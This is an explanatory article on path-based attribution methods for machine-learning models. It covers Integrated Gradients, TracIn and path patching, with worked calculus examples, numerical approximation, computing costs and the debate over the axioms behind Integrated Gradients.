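# Path-based attribution: Integrated Gradients, TracIn and path patching

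## What path-based attribution tries to explain

Path-based attribution is a family of methods for explaining the behaviour of machine-learning models. Each method relates a change in a number the model produces, such as its score for the label "cat", to causes that lie along a path. The result, called an attribution, is a set of scores, one for each cause. Integrated Gradients scores the parts of an input, TracIn scores the examples in the training data, and path patching measures routes through the model's computation.

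*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced Integrated Gradients, which was developed at Google. Sundararajan and three other Google researchers later developed TracIn, introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020). Wang and colleagues developed path patching separately in 2022 to study how components of a language model affect one another, and *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended it to any set of paths in any network.

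### Models, losses and training steps

Here, a model is a function that turns numbers into other numbers. Its inputs are called features. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a 200-by-200-pixel colour photograph, which has 120,000 features because each pixel has three brightness values, for red, green and blue. The output may be a price, a probability or a score for each possible label.

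The function also contains adjustable numbers, called parameters. The same textbook compares them to knobs, where each setting gives a different program and fixing the knobs gives one particular model. A neural network is a model made of many simple transformations in a chain, and its parameters are the weights and offsets inside those transformations.

The loss measures how bad a given setting of the model's parameters is. It is a number that grows as the model's prediction moves away from the correct answer. For numerical predictions, a common choice is the squared error. Training is the search for parameters that make the loss small over a collection of examples with known answers.

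The search relies on gradients. If one input to a function changes by a tiny amount while the others stay fixed, the output changes by roughly that amount times a slope. The gradient is the list of these slopes, one per input. Two gradients of a neural network matter here. Integrated Gradients uses the slopes of the output with respect to the features, with the parameters fixed. TracIn uses the slopes of the loss with respect to the parameters, with the data fixed.

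A training step moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate, a small number that the developer sets, controls how far. Computing the gradient over the whole training set at every step can require too much computation to be practical, so the simplest version of the stochastic gradient method uses one training example, picked at random, for each step (*Deep Learning: An Introduction for Applied Mathematicians*, 2018). Most developers instead use a small batch, typically of 10 to 1,000 examples according to Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*.

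Suppose a model $f(x) = wx$ has one parameter, $w$, which starts at 1, and its only training example has $x = 2$ and correct answer 6. The prediction is 2 and the squared error is $(2-6)^2 = 16$. The slope of the loss with respect to $w$ is $2 \times (2-6) \times 2 = -16$, so raising $w$ lowers the loss. With a learning rate of 0.05, the first training step raises $w$ by $0.05 \times 16 = 0.8$, to 1.8. The new prediction is 3.6 and the loss falls to 5.76. The sequence of values that $w$ takes over all the steps is the training trajectory. For a large network, each point on the trajectory is a list of millions or billions of numbers, but the rule for getting from one point to the next is the same.

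### A change between two end points

Suppose a trained network gives a photograph a score of 0.9 for the label "fireboat". Someone who asks why might want to know which pixels raised the score, which training photographs led the network to respond this way, or which parts of the network connect the pixels to the score. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that these are versions of one problem. In each, the researcher wants a function that assigns scores for a given output, either to input features, to training examples or to internal components. Separate research communities have worked on each version, largely in isolation and with different words for similar ideas.

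The answers have different uses. One user Sundararajan and colleagues have in mind is a doctor who wants to see which part of a medical image led to a network's prediction. Garima and colleagues want to find mislabelled training data so that somebody can fix it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues look for the parts of a network that matter for a behaviour, as a step towards analysing its mechanisms and possible failures.

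Dividing a score of 0.9 among the pixels requires something to compare it with. When people blame an outcome on a cause, they implicitly compare it with what would have happened without that cause. Sundararajan and colleagues use this to justify a baseline, which is an input that represents the absence of the features. For photographs, they suggest an entirely black image. If the network's fireboat score for the black image is 0.02, the difference to divide among the pixels is 0.88.

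TracIn also needs a comparison, but it keeps the photograph the same and compares the network before and after training. The quantity to divide is the difference between the two losses on that photograph. Path patching uses a fixed network and two inputs. The researcher wants to explain the output on a reference input, and takes substitute values from a counterfactual input, such as another photograph or sentence.

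A pixel can have a high score relative to a black image and a low score relative to another image without contradiction. Neither score contains information about which training photographs mattered.

### Why the slope at one point is not enough

The attribution that takes the least compute is the gradient of a network's output at a given input. This works well for a linear model because each feature's slope is the same everywhere, so multiplying the slope by the change in the feature gives exactly that feature's contribution to the change in the output. People who work with linear models routinely check these products when a prediction seems wrong, and the gradient is the natural extension to neural networks.

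The trouble is that a neural network's slopes change from place to place. Sundararajan and colleagues show what can go wrong with a network of one feature and one ReLU. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, is a common building block that returns 0 for any negative number and returns every other number unchanged. The network is

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x),$$

the baseline is $x = 0$ and the actual input is $x = 2$. At the baseline the output is $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1) = 0$. At the input it is $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(-1) = 1$. The output has risen by 1, and since $x$ is the only feature there is, $x$ must be responsible for all of it.

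Yet the gradient at the input is 0, because the function rises with slope 1 until $x$ reaches 1 and is flat after that, and the input is on the flat part. Multiplying the gradient by the value of the feature does not help, because $2 \times 0$ is still 0. Using the gradient at the baseline instead overestimates the change, because a slope of 1 over a distance of 2 gives a predicted rise of 2, twice the actual rise.

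Adding up the slope along the whole path from 0 to 2 does work. The stretch from 0 to 1 contributes $1 \times 1$ and the stretch from 1 to 2 contributes $0 \times 1$, for a total of 1.

The zero gradient at $x = 2$ correctly shows that a small change to $x$ would not alter the output. It doesn't explain why the output is 1 rather than 0, because the output has levelled off, or saturated, at that point. Sundararajan and colleagues say that in practice this problem makes raw gradients highlight irrelevant features, and they give a photograph of a fireboat as an example. The example shows that the problem can arise in a real image classifier, but not how often it does.

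### Adding up slopes along a curve

With one feature there is only one way to get from 0 to 2 without doubling back. With 120,000 features there are infinitely many curves from the baseline to the input, and the sum needs a version of calculus that works along curves. Strang and Herman, in *Conservative Vector Fields*, state the result, the fundamental theorem for line integrals. In words: walk along a curve from a start point to an end point, at each moment multiply the slope of the function in the direction of travel by the length of the tiny step, and add up all the products. The total is the value of the function at the end minus its value at the start. In symbols, for a curve $C$ that $\mathbf{r}(t)$ traces as $t$ runs from $a$ to $b$,

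$$\int_C \nabla f \cdot d\mathbf{r} = f(\mathbf{r}(b)) - f(\mathbf{r}(a)).$$

Here $\nabla f$ is the gradient. By the chain rule, the integrand is the rate at which $f$ changes as $t$ increases, so by the fundamental theorem of calculus its integral is the total change in $f$ between the endpoints. The theorem holds for any number of variables (Paul's Online Notes, *Fundamental Theorem for Line Integrals*), so it applies when the input is a photograph as well as when $f$ has only two variables.

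An example from Strang and Herman shows how the theorem becomes a method of attribution. Their function is $f(x, y) = x^2 + 2y^2$, and their curve is the straight line from $(0,0)$ to $(2,2)$. The function rises from 0 to 12 along this line, and the integral is also 12. The dot product in the formula is a sum of one term for $x$ and one for $y$, so we can integrate each term separately. The results, 4 for $x$ and 8 for $y$, are their attribution scores. The scores add up to the whole change in the function, a property called completeness.

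Strang and Herman also picture three hikers who climb from a base camp to the top of a mountain by different routes. Gravity does the same total work on each hiker because the work depends only on the start and end points. The theorem guarantees that the total in the formula is also the same for every path between two points, but the separate terms can depend on the path. For $f(x, y) = xy$ between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, the straight line gives $x$ and $y$ half the credit each, while a path that changes only $x$ and then only $y$ gives all the credit to $y$.

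Integrated Gradients applies the gradient theorem directly. The function is the network's output, the curve is the straight line from the baseline to the actual input, and each feature's score is its own term of the integral. The textbook theorem requires a gradient that is continuous along the curve, but a ReLU has a kink where the slope jumps. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore state completeness for functions that are differentiable almost everywhere, a class in which they include networks made of ReLUs and other standard parts. In the saturation example, the kink is the single point $x = 1$, which adds nothing to the integral. The identity is exact when the integral is exact, but in practice a computer has to approximate the integral with a finite sum.

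TracIn imitates the fundamental theorem of calculus in the space of parameters. Garima and colleagues name the theorem as their inspiration, but note that it requires a continuous curve, whereas training proceeds in separate jumps. In the idealised form of the method, the scores still add up exactly to the total reduction in loss. Suppose the loss on a test photograph starts at 10, and three training steps, on example A, example B and example A again, take it to 7, then 8, then 4. A gets a score of $3 + 4 = 7$ for reducing the loss, and B gets $-1$ for increasing it. The scores add up to 6, the fall from 10 to 4, because each intermediate loss is added once and subtracted once.

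The practical form of TracIn estimates each reduction in loss from gradients instead of measuring it, so the accounting is no longer exact. In the one-parameter model above, the slope of $-16$ and the step of 0.8 give a predicted fall of 12.8 in the loss on the training example, but the actual fall is 10.24 because the slope flattens during the step. With a learning rate ten times smaller, the predicted fall is 1.28 and the actual fall is about 1.25. TracIn therefore follows the theorem more closely when the training steps are smaller.

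### Three meanings of "path"

Both of these paths are sequences of points at which someone can evaluate a gradient. The path in path patching is not.

| Method | What "path" means | End points of the comparison | What receives a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | Integration path: a continuous curve through the space of possible inputs | Baseline and actual input | Input features |
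| TracIn | Training trajectory: the sequence of parameter values during training | Parameters before and after training | Training examples |
| Path patching | Computational path: one route from input to output through the network | Reference input and counterfactual input | Routes, singly or in sets |

A computational path is a route through a network's computational graph, in which the nodes are operations and the edges are the values passed between them. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use an example with two layers in sequence, each of which adds its result to its input. Because each layer's input also passes around the layer unchanged, there are four routes from input to output: through both layers, through only the first, through only the second, and through neither.

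To find out what a route contributes, the researcher recomputes the output with that route carrying values from the counterfactual input while the others keep their values from the reference input. This is substitution. The values on the route switch from one set to the other at once, with no curve between them and nothing to integrate. When Zhang and colleagues sort attribution methods by technique, they accordingly put Integrated Gradients and TracIn together, under gradient methods that trace a path, and list path patching under direct perturbation, beside the practice of deleting a training example and retraining. (A gradient-based relative, attribution path patching, does appear with the path-tracing methods.)

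Integrated Gradients and path patching both refer to paths, but the line-integral theorem that makes the scores of Integrated Gradients add up does not apply to path patching, which substitutes values one route at a time. Suppose that a network multiplies the values from two routes, both equal to 1 on the reference input and 0 on the counterfactual. Patching either route alone lowers the product from 1 to 0, and so does patching both, so the separate effects sum to twice the joint effect.

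## Integrated Gradients: definition and calculation

Sundararajan and colleagues define the Integrated Gradients (IG) score of feature $i$ as

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(p(\alpha)\big)\, d\alpha, \qquad p(\alpha) = (1 - \alpha)\,x' + \alpha\, x.$$

Here $F$ is the network with its parameters fixed, $x$ is the actual input and $x'$ is the baseline. $F$ must return a single number, so for a classifier with many labels, we first pick the label to explain. $F$ can return either the probability of that label or its logit, the raw score that the network converts into a probability at the end. The two choices generally lead to different attributions.

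The variable $\alpha$ is a position on the straight line from the baseline ($\alpha = 0$) to the actual input ($\alpha = 1$), and $p(\alpha)$ is the point at that position. If the input is a photograph and the baseline is a black image, the points in between are darkened copies of the photograph. The partial derivative is the slope of the output with respect to feature $i$ at one of these points. Because $\alpha$ runs over an interval of length 1, the integral is the average of that slope along the line. The factor in front of the integral is the feature's change in value from the baseline to the input. A feature's score is therefore this change times the average slope, so a feature with the same value in the baseline and the input scores zero, regardless of its slope.

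### Why the scores add up

On a straight line, the line-integral theorem gives completeness in a few steps. Write $s_i(\alpha)$ for the slope of the output with respect to feature $i$ at position $\alpha$. As $\alpha$ increases, every feature moves at once, and feature $i$ moves at the constant rate $x_i - x_i'$. The output therefore changes at the rate

$$\frac{dF}{d\alpha} = (x_1 - x_1')\, s_1(\alpha) + \dots + (x_n - x_n')\, s_n(\alpha).$$

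Now integrate both sides from 0 to 1. The left side becomes $F(x) - F(x')$, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. On the right, the integral of the sum is the sum of the integrals, and each of those is the IG score of one feature. So

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x').$$

For a ReLU network, this argument works if the line crosses the kinks at isolated points rather than running along one. It doesn't depend on what the network has learned or whether the baseline is sensible, so completeness would also hold for a network with random parameters and a baseline of random noise.

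### A function small enough to integrate by hand

Take $F(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2^2$, with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 2)$. The output rises from 0 to 4 along the straight line between them, which consists of the points $(\alpha, 2\alpha)$ for $0 \le \alpha \le 1$.

The slope with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2^2$, which is $4\alpha^2$ on the line. Its average over $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 is $4/3$, and $x_1$ changes by 1, so its score is $4/3$. The slope with respect to $x_2$ is $2x_1x_2$, which is also $4\alpha^2$ on the line. Since $x_2$ changes by 2, its score is $8/3$. The two scores sum to 4, which equals the change in the function's value along the line.

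A common shortcut, gradient times input, multiplies each feature's value by its slope at the actual input. Both slopes are 4 there, so the scores are 4 and 8. Their sum is 12, three times the change in the output, because the slopes grow along the line and at the input are three times their average.

In this example, gradient times input gives scores in the right proportions but at the wrong scale. For other functions, the proportions can be wrong too. With $F = x_1 + x_2^2$ and the input $(1, 1)$, IG gives both features a score of 1, while gradient times input gives 1 and 2.

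For some networks, one gradient is enough to calculate Integrated Gradients. If multiplying the input by any positive number multiplies the output by the same number, the gradient is constant along a straight line from a zero baseline to the input. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) uses this property, which ReLU networks have when they contain no bias terms. The result doesn't carry over directly to other baselines or to networks with bias terms.

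### From an integral to a finite sum

The integral for a real network rarely has a usable formula, so software evaluates the slope at a limited number of points and averages. With $m$ steps, the approximation that Sundararajan and colleagues give is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x_i') \times \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\left(x' + \frac{k}{m}(x - x')\right)}{\partial x_i}.$$

This divides the line into $m$ equal intervals and uses the slope at the right-hand end of each. With four steps, the points in the example are $\alpha = 0.25$, $0.5$, $0.75$ and $1$, where the slope $4\alpha^2$ is $0.25$, $1$, $2.25$ and $4$, which average $1.875$. Using the middle of each interval instead gives $1.3125$, much closer to the true value of $4/3$, with the same number of gradients.

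| Calculation | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact integral | 1.3333 | 2.6667 | 4 |
| Four right-end points | 1.875 | 3.75 | 5.625 |
| Four midpoints | 1.3125 | 2.625 | 3.9375 |
| Gradient times input | 4 | 8 | 12 |

The right-end sum is 41% too high because the slope rises along the line, which makes the right end of each interval its steepest point. The midpoint sum is less than 2% too low. To get the total within 5%, the right-end rule needs 31 steps here and the midpoint rule needs three.

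Random sampling converges more slowly than evenly spaced sampling. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues, 2026) analyses a variant of IG and shows that, for smooth functions, the error shrinks in proportion to $1/m$ with $m$ evenly spaced points and $1/\sqrt{m}$ with $m$ random points. At those rates, cutting the error to a tenth takes ten times as many evenly spaced points or a hundred times as many random ones.

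Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to approximate the integral to within 5%. For a translation system they used 100 to 1,000 steps, which they attributed to the network being highly nonlinear. Hesse and colleagues chose 128 steps for AlexNet, an image classifier, after comparing the scores from different step counts with those from 300 steps.

Swain and Singhi (2024), in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, report slower convergence on another image classifier, InceptionV3, so the number of points that is enough for one network may not be enough for another. They measured how far the scores were from summing to the difference between the model's output for the photograph and for the baseline. Across about 40,000 photographs, the average relative error was 71% with 16 points, 37% with 32, 17% with 64 and 6.6% with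 128.

### What the completeness check can detect

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend that developers add up the scores, compare the total with $F(x) - F(x')$, and take more steps if the two differ too much. The check adds almost no computation and doesn't require knowing the true scores. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for sums of this kind, the gap between the total and $F(x) - F(x')$ equals the numerical error in the total.

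The completeness gap measures only the error in approximating the integral. The exact integral satisfies completeness for any baseline, so a small gap is not evidence that a black image was the right baseline or that the network relies on the highest-scoring pixels.

Even as a test of numerical error, the check is weak because errors in separate features can cancel. Take $F = x_1^2 - x_2^2$ with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 1)$. The exact scores are 1 and $-1$. A right-endpoint sum with four steps gives 1.25 and $-1.25$. These add up to 0, which matches the change in the output, although each score is off by 0.25. Swain and Singhi acknowledge this and treat the gap between the summed scores and the output change as a lower bound on the true error. They still use it because they expect badly wrong scores to leave a large gap on average.

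A stricter test checks whether the individual scores stop changing as the number of steps grows. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) applies both tests to a related method, which integrates gradients to score routes through an image classifier. The gap was already below 1% of the output change with 8 steps. At 64 steps, the errors in the individual scores, measured against a 512-step run, were at least a hundred times smaller than a typical score.

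Changing the definition can also cause a gap. Kamalov and colleagues propose a variant that gives less weight to slopes near the baseline. In its simplest form, it multiplies each slope by $\alpha$, so the scores for $x_1 x_2^2$ become 1 and 2. They sum to 3 instead of 4, and adding more steps will not close this gap.

### Better places to take the gradient

Evenly spaced points are inefficient if slopes change quickly on one stretch of the line and slowly elsewhere. Swain and Singhi found that for InceptionV3 the fast stretch is around $\alpha = 0.1$, where the darkened photograph becomes bright enough for the network to detect its contents. They estimated the best spacing from 200 images and reused it for all the others. This reduced the relative error from 71% to 40% with 16 points and from 17% to 12% with 64, but made almost no difference with 128.

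Other results on uneven spacing are mixed. *Non-Uniform Interpolation in Integrated Gradients for Low-Latency Explainable-AI* (2023) reports that uneven spacing reached the same completeness tolerance in fewer steps than even spacing, and that finding the spacing took at most 3.2% of the run time. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) introduces an adaptive scheme for its own variant of IG and reports that the scheme has only a minor effect on ordinary IG. Uneven spacing looks most useful when very few steps are possible.

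Feng and colleagues instead change the network to suit the integral. They start from Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a classical rule that chooses both the points and their weights. With $m$ points, it is exact for every polynomial of degree up to $2m - 1$. In the running example, the slopes have degree 2 in $\alpha$, so two points, at about 0.211 and 0.789, are enough to give exactly $4/3$ and $8/3$.

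To apply this, they built a network for graph data whose only nonlinear operation is $z + \theta z^2$, where $\theta$ is a learned parameter. Each block at most doubles the degree of the polynomial, so four blocks give a degree of at most 16. The gradients then have degree at most 15, and eight points suffice. In their test, the completeness gap fell to the limit of 32-bit arithmetic at eight points, while the trapezoid and Simpson rules left a visible error with few points. The restricted network lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on four of five datasets and gained slightly on the fifth.

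The guarantee doesn't cover ReLUs or the softmax operation that turns logits into probabilities, so it is little help in explaining existing networks. An exact method exists for networks built only from piecewise linear operations, but according to Swain and Singhi it takes about 14,000 gradient computations per image on large models.

### Scores for words

IG needs inputs that can vary continuously, which restricts its use in some fields. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) notes that banks' forecasting systems often sort balances and loan attributes into discrete buckets, and that a point halfway between two runs may not be a valid input. Text has the same problem, since no word is halfway between "good" and "morning".

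Language models do, however, convert each token (a word or a piece of one) into an embedding, a list of numbers that the rest of the network works with. IG treats every number in the embedding as a feature. To get one score for token $t$, add up the scores of its dimensions:

$$\mathrm{IG}(t) = \sum_{j} (e_{tj} - b_{tj}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial e_{tj}}\, d\alpha,$$

where $e_{tj}$ is the $j$-th number in the token's embedding, $b_{tj}$ is its baseline value, and the slope is the one at position $\alpha$ on the line. Adding up preserves completeness, and the same step turns the three colour scores of a pixel into one. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a recent use, in which each token's line starts at the embedding of a special "mask" token. Tokens that carry no content can be left out of the comparison by giving them the same embedding at both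 ends. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) does this for the markers that separate and pad texts, which therefore score zero.

Some researchers combine the dimensions with a norm instead, such as the square root of the sum of squares. If a token's two dimensions score $0.5$ and $-0.3$, the sum is $0.2$ and the norm is about $0.58$. A norm breaks completeness and, as Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) point out in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, makes it impossible to separate positive influence from negative.

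Researchers sometimes discard the sign of attribution scores deliberately. In *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, Wang and Atanasova (2025) identified the five most important words in a question so they could feed them back to a language model that was revising its own explanation. They took the absolute value of each question token's score for each answer token, then summed these values over the answer tokens and over the tokens in each word. This kept positive and negative scores from cancelling, and they didn't need the sign because they were only ranking the words.

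### The cost in large language models

IG requires roughly one gradient computation per step. The points on a straight line are known in advance, so a computer can process many at once, but the total work still grows in proportion to the number of steps. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) confirms this in its timings.

For a language model, computing each gradient requires a forward and a backward pass through the whole network, and each token of the answer needs its own integral. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* uses a reference range of 20 to 1,000 steps for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Attributing a 20-token answer therefore requires computing 400 to 20,000 gradients.

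Comparing the input with several baselines multiplies the number of gradient evaluations again. *XU-RS* (2026) describes a calculation with 128 reference embeddings, using 512 points for 123 of them and 2,048 for the other five, which took 73,216 gradient evaluations in total. Using 2,048 points for every embedding would have taken 262,144. Nobody ran that version, so the accuracy lost by using fewer points is unknown.

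To reduce this computation, some researchers use a single gradient instead. *ABLE* (2026), which compares language models by their attributions, uses gradient times input partly because it takes only one forward and one backward pass. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) propose token scores that need only one backward pass, whereas IG needs one for every step. These single-gradient scores measure sensitivity at the actual input, so they can miss a feature whose effect has saturated.

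### The first applications

Sundararajan and colleagues applied IG to two image networks, two text networks and a chemistry model. One of the image networks graded diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that damages the eye, from photographs of the retina. The scores clustered on a few pixels that appeared to be lesions. Pixels around the edge of a lesion had positive scores and pixels inside it had negative ones, so the researchers concluded that the network was focusing on the boundary.

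One of the text networks sorted questions by answer type, such as number, date or yes/no. Many high-scoring words matched rules people already used, such as "how many" for a number. The scores also suggested a new rule, that "total number" signals a numeric answer. In "did charles oakley play more minutes than robert parish?", the word "charles" counted toward a yes/no answer, presumably an accident of the training data. In the translation system, the German "morgen" was attributed mostly to "morning", and "und" to "and".

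These examples are suggestive, but they are few and were judged by whether the highlighted parts made sense to a person. A network can rely on things that make no sense to a person, so a faithful explanation can look wrong.

The chemistry result is more convincing because the researchers could check it against the network's architecture, without relying on IG. The network predicted whether a molecule is active against a given target, such as a protein, from descriptions of each atom and each pair of atoms. For one molecule, bonded pairs contributed 46% of the prediction score and all other pairs contributed $-3\%$. On a different version of the network, called W1N2, several atoms in the same molecule had identical attributions even though they were bonded to different atoms. An atom's neighbours ought to matter, so the researchers examined the architecture and found a design fault. It didn't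 fully combine the information about atoms with the information about pairs, so any two atoms of the same type, with the same number of bonds of each kind, had to contribute equally.

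## The axioms and the claims of uniqueness

The straight line is only one route from the baseline to the input. Any curve $\gamma$ that starts at the baseline $x'$ and ends at the input $x$ gives each feature a score:

$$A_i^{\gamma}(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\gamma(t))}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{d\gamma_i(t)}{dt}\, dt.$$

Here $\gamma(t)$ is the point the curve has reached at time $t$, and $\gamma_i(t)$ is the value of feature $i$ there. The last factor is the rate at which feature $i$ changes, so a feature gains or loses credit only while it changes. A method that uses this formula is a path method. On the straight line, every feature changes at the constant rate $x_i - x_i'$ and the formula becomes IG.

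Every path method satisfies completeness, by the line-integral theorem, so completeness is no reason to prefer one path over another. Sundararajan and colleagues instead argued for the straight line with axioms, properties that they thought any attribution method should have. They used axioms because they couldn't think of an experiment that would distinguish a faulty method from a network that really depends on odd features. They claimed that IG is the only path method that satisfies their axioms. This is false as they stated it, but later theorems establish it under stronger axioms.

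### Sensitivity, dummy and linearity

Sensitivity requires that if the input and the baseline differ in exactly one feature and have different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero score. The plain gradient breaks this axiom in the saturation example, where it gives $x$ a score of 0.

Deconvolution and guided backpropagation, two earlier methods for explaining image networks, break it as well. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with the network

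$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big).$$

If $x_1$ stays at 3, raising $x_2$ from 0 to 1 lowers the output from 2 to 1. Both methods send a signal backwards from the output and set it to zero at any ReLU where it is negative. The signal arriving at $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ is never positive, so $x_2$ gets a score of 0 for every input.

The dummy axiom requires that a feature the function does not depend on score 0. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) found in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that some published methods break this axiom. Suppose a model returns $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, but the two are always equal in the data. A method that fills in a missing $x_1$ with its expected value given $x_2$ will credit $x_2$, because knowing $x_2$ is enough to predict the output. That credit may be useful information about the data, but it is wrong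 as a description of the model, which ignores $x_2$.

Linearity requires that if a model's output is $aF + bG$, each feature's score is $a$ times its score for $F$ plus $b$ times its score for $G$. Path methods satisfy this as long as they use the same path for every model, since slopes combine in the same way. Taking absolute values of the scores afterwards breaks linearity. For $F = x$ and $G = -x$, with $x$ going from 0 to 1, the absolute scores are both 1, but $F + G$ is always 0, so its score is 0 instead of the 2 that linearity requires.

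### Two networks that compute the same function

Implementation invariance requires two networks that give the same output for every input to get the same attributions, however differently their developers built them. Compare $f$ above with

$$g(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big).$$

When $x_1$ is at least 1, the inner expressions are equal. When it is below 1, neither inner expression is positive, so the outer ReLU returns 0 in both networks. The two networks therefore compute the same function.

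DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divide the output among the units of the last layer, then work backwards one layer at a time. Sundararajan and colleagues report that both give different scores to $f$ and $g$ at the input $(3, 1)$. The calculation for DeepLIFT's basic rule, with baseline $(0, 0)$, can be done by hand.

In $f$, the inner expression rises by 2, from $-1$ to 1, with 3 coming from $x_1$ and $-1$ from $x_2$. The outer ReLU rises half as much, from 0 to 1, so DeepLIFT halves both contributions, to 1.5 and $-0.5$. In $g$, the unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)$ rises from 0 to 2 and $x_2$ again contributes $-1$. The inner expression therefore rises from 0 to 1, as does the outer ReLU, so the contributions stay at 2 and $-1$.

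IG gives $x_1$ a score of 1.5 and $x_2$ a score of $-0.5$ in both networks. Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, both outputs are 0 for the first half, then have a slope of 1 in $x_1$ and $-1$ in $x_2$. The scores are therefore $3 \times 0.5$ and $-1 \times 0.5$.

DeepLIFT fails here because it replaces each slope with a ratio of finite changes. With ordinary slopes, the chain rule makes the result independent of the intermediate steps, but the rule doesn't generally hold for ratios of finite changes.

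### The argument of 2017

Attribution resembles an older problem in economics, that of dividing the cost of a shared project among participants when the cost depends on how much each of them demands. Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published a solution in 1974 that uses the same calculation as IG with a baseline of zero. In 2004, Eric Friedman proved that certain axioms for cost sharing lead to path methods.

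Sundararajan and colleagues took their argument from this literature. Citing Friedman, they claimed that only path methods always satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. They then claimed that IG is the only path method that preserves symmetry.

Two features are symmetric if swapping their values never changes the output, like $x_1$ and $x_2$ in $\mathrm{sigmoid}(x_1 + x_2)$. A method preserves symmetry if symmetric features get equal scores whenever their values are equal in both the input and the baseline. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, illustrate how a path can fail to preserve symmetry, using the function $x_1x_2$ and paths from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. If the path is drawn in the unit square with $x_1$ on the horizontal axis, the score of $x_1$ is the area under the path and the score of $x_2$ is the area above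 it. The diagonal gives both features the same score, but a path that bows to one side gives one feature a higher score than the other.

The proof generalizes this picture. Suppose the path from a baseline of all zeros to an input of all ones leaves the diagonal. Then on some stretch of the path one feature, say $x_1$, is larger than another, $x_2$, and the two are equal at both ends. Now choose a symmetric function that behaves like $x_1x_2$ on that stretch and is constant before and after it. On the stretch, the slope for $x_1$ is $x_2$, the smaller value, and the slope for $x_2$ is $x_1$. Both features change by the same amount, so $x_2$ gets more credit even though the function treats them identically.

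### What the argument missed

Sundararajan and colleagues noticed that an average of several path methods satisfies the same four axioms. A bigger problem for the uniqueness claim is that a cost-sharing theorem applies only when costs do not fall as somebody demands more and nobody's share is negative. Neural networks can violate both conditions, since their output can fall as a feature rises and their attributions can be negative.

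*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) shows that Friedman's theorem doesn't carry over from cost sharing. Friedman's paths are monotone, meaning each feature moves in only one direction. Without the restrictions of cost sharing, paths that double back also satisfy the four axioms and can produce strange scores, such as $(1, -1)$ for $x_1x_2$.

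One path that does this starts at $(0,0)$, raises $x_2$ to 1, raises $x_1$ to 1 and then lowers $x_2$ back to 0, ending at $(1,0)$. The feature $x_1$ rises while $x_2$ is 1, so $x_1$ scores 1. Then $x_2$ falls while $x_1$ is 1, so $x_2$ scores $-1$. The scores add up to the change in the output, which is 0. But $x_2$ gets a negative score even though it has the same value in the baseline and the input.

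Sundararajan and colleagues also made a smaller error when they wrote that completeness implies sensitivity. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn point out that in general it doesn't. For $F = x_1(1 - x_2)$, the output rises from 0 to 1 between the same two points, and only $x_1$ differs between them. But on the path that doubles back, $x_1$ scores 0 and $x_2$ scores 1. These scores satisfy completeness but give all the credit to the wrong feature. The implication does hold for monotone paths, because a feature with equal values at both ends stays constant along the path.

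The symmetry step fails for a different reason. The axiom applies only when two features have equal values in the baseline and equal values in the input, so a method can satisfy it by using the straight line in those cases and another curve in the rest. Lerma and Lucas constructed such a method. Its curve from $(0,0)$ to $(1,2)$ is $(t^2,\, t^2 + t)$, which gives scores of $7/6$ and $5/6$ for $x_1x_2$, whereas IG gives each feature 1.

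They intended their curves to be monotone, which isn't always true: from $(0,0)$ to $(1,3)$, the first feature dips below 0 before it rises. This doesn't save the original theorem. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give another counterexample in which the features never turn back:

$$\gamma_i(t) = x_i' + (x_i - x_i')\, t^{(x_i - x_i')^2}.$$

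If two features change by the same amount, they change at the same rate along the path and symmetry holds, but if the amounts differ, one feature changes faster than the other.

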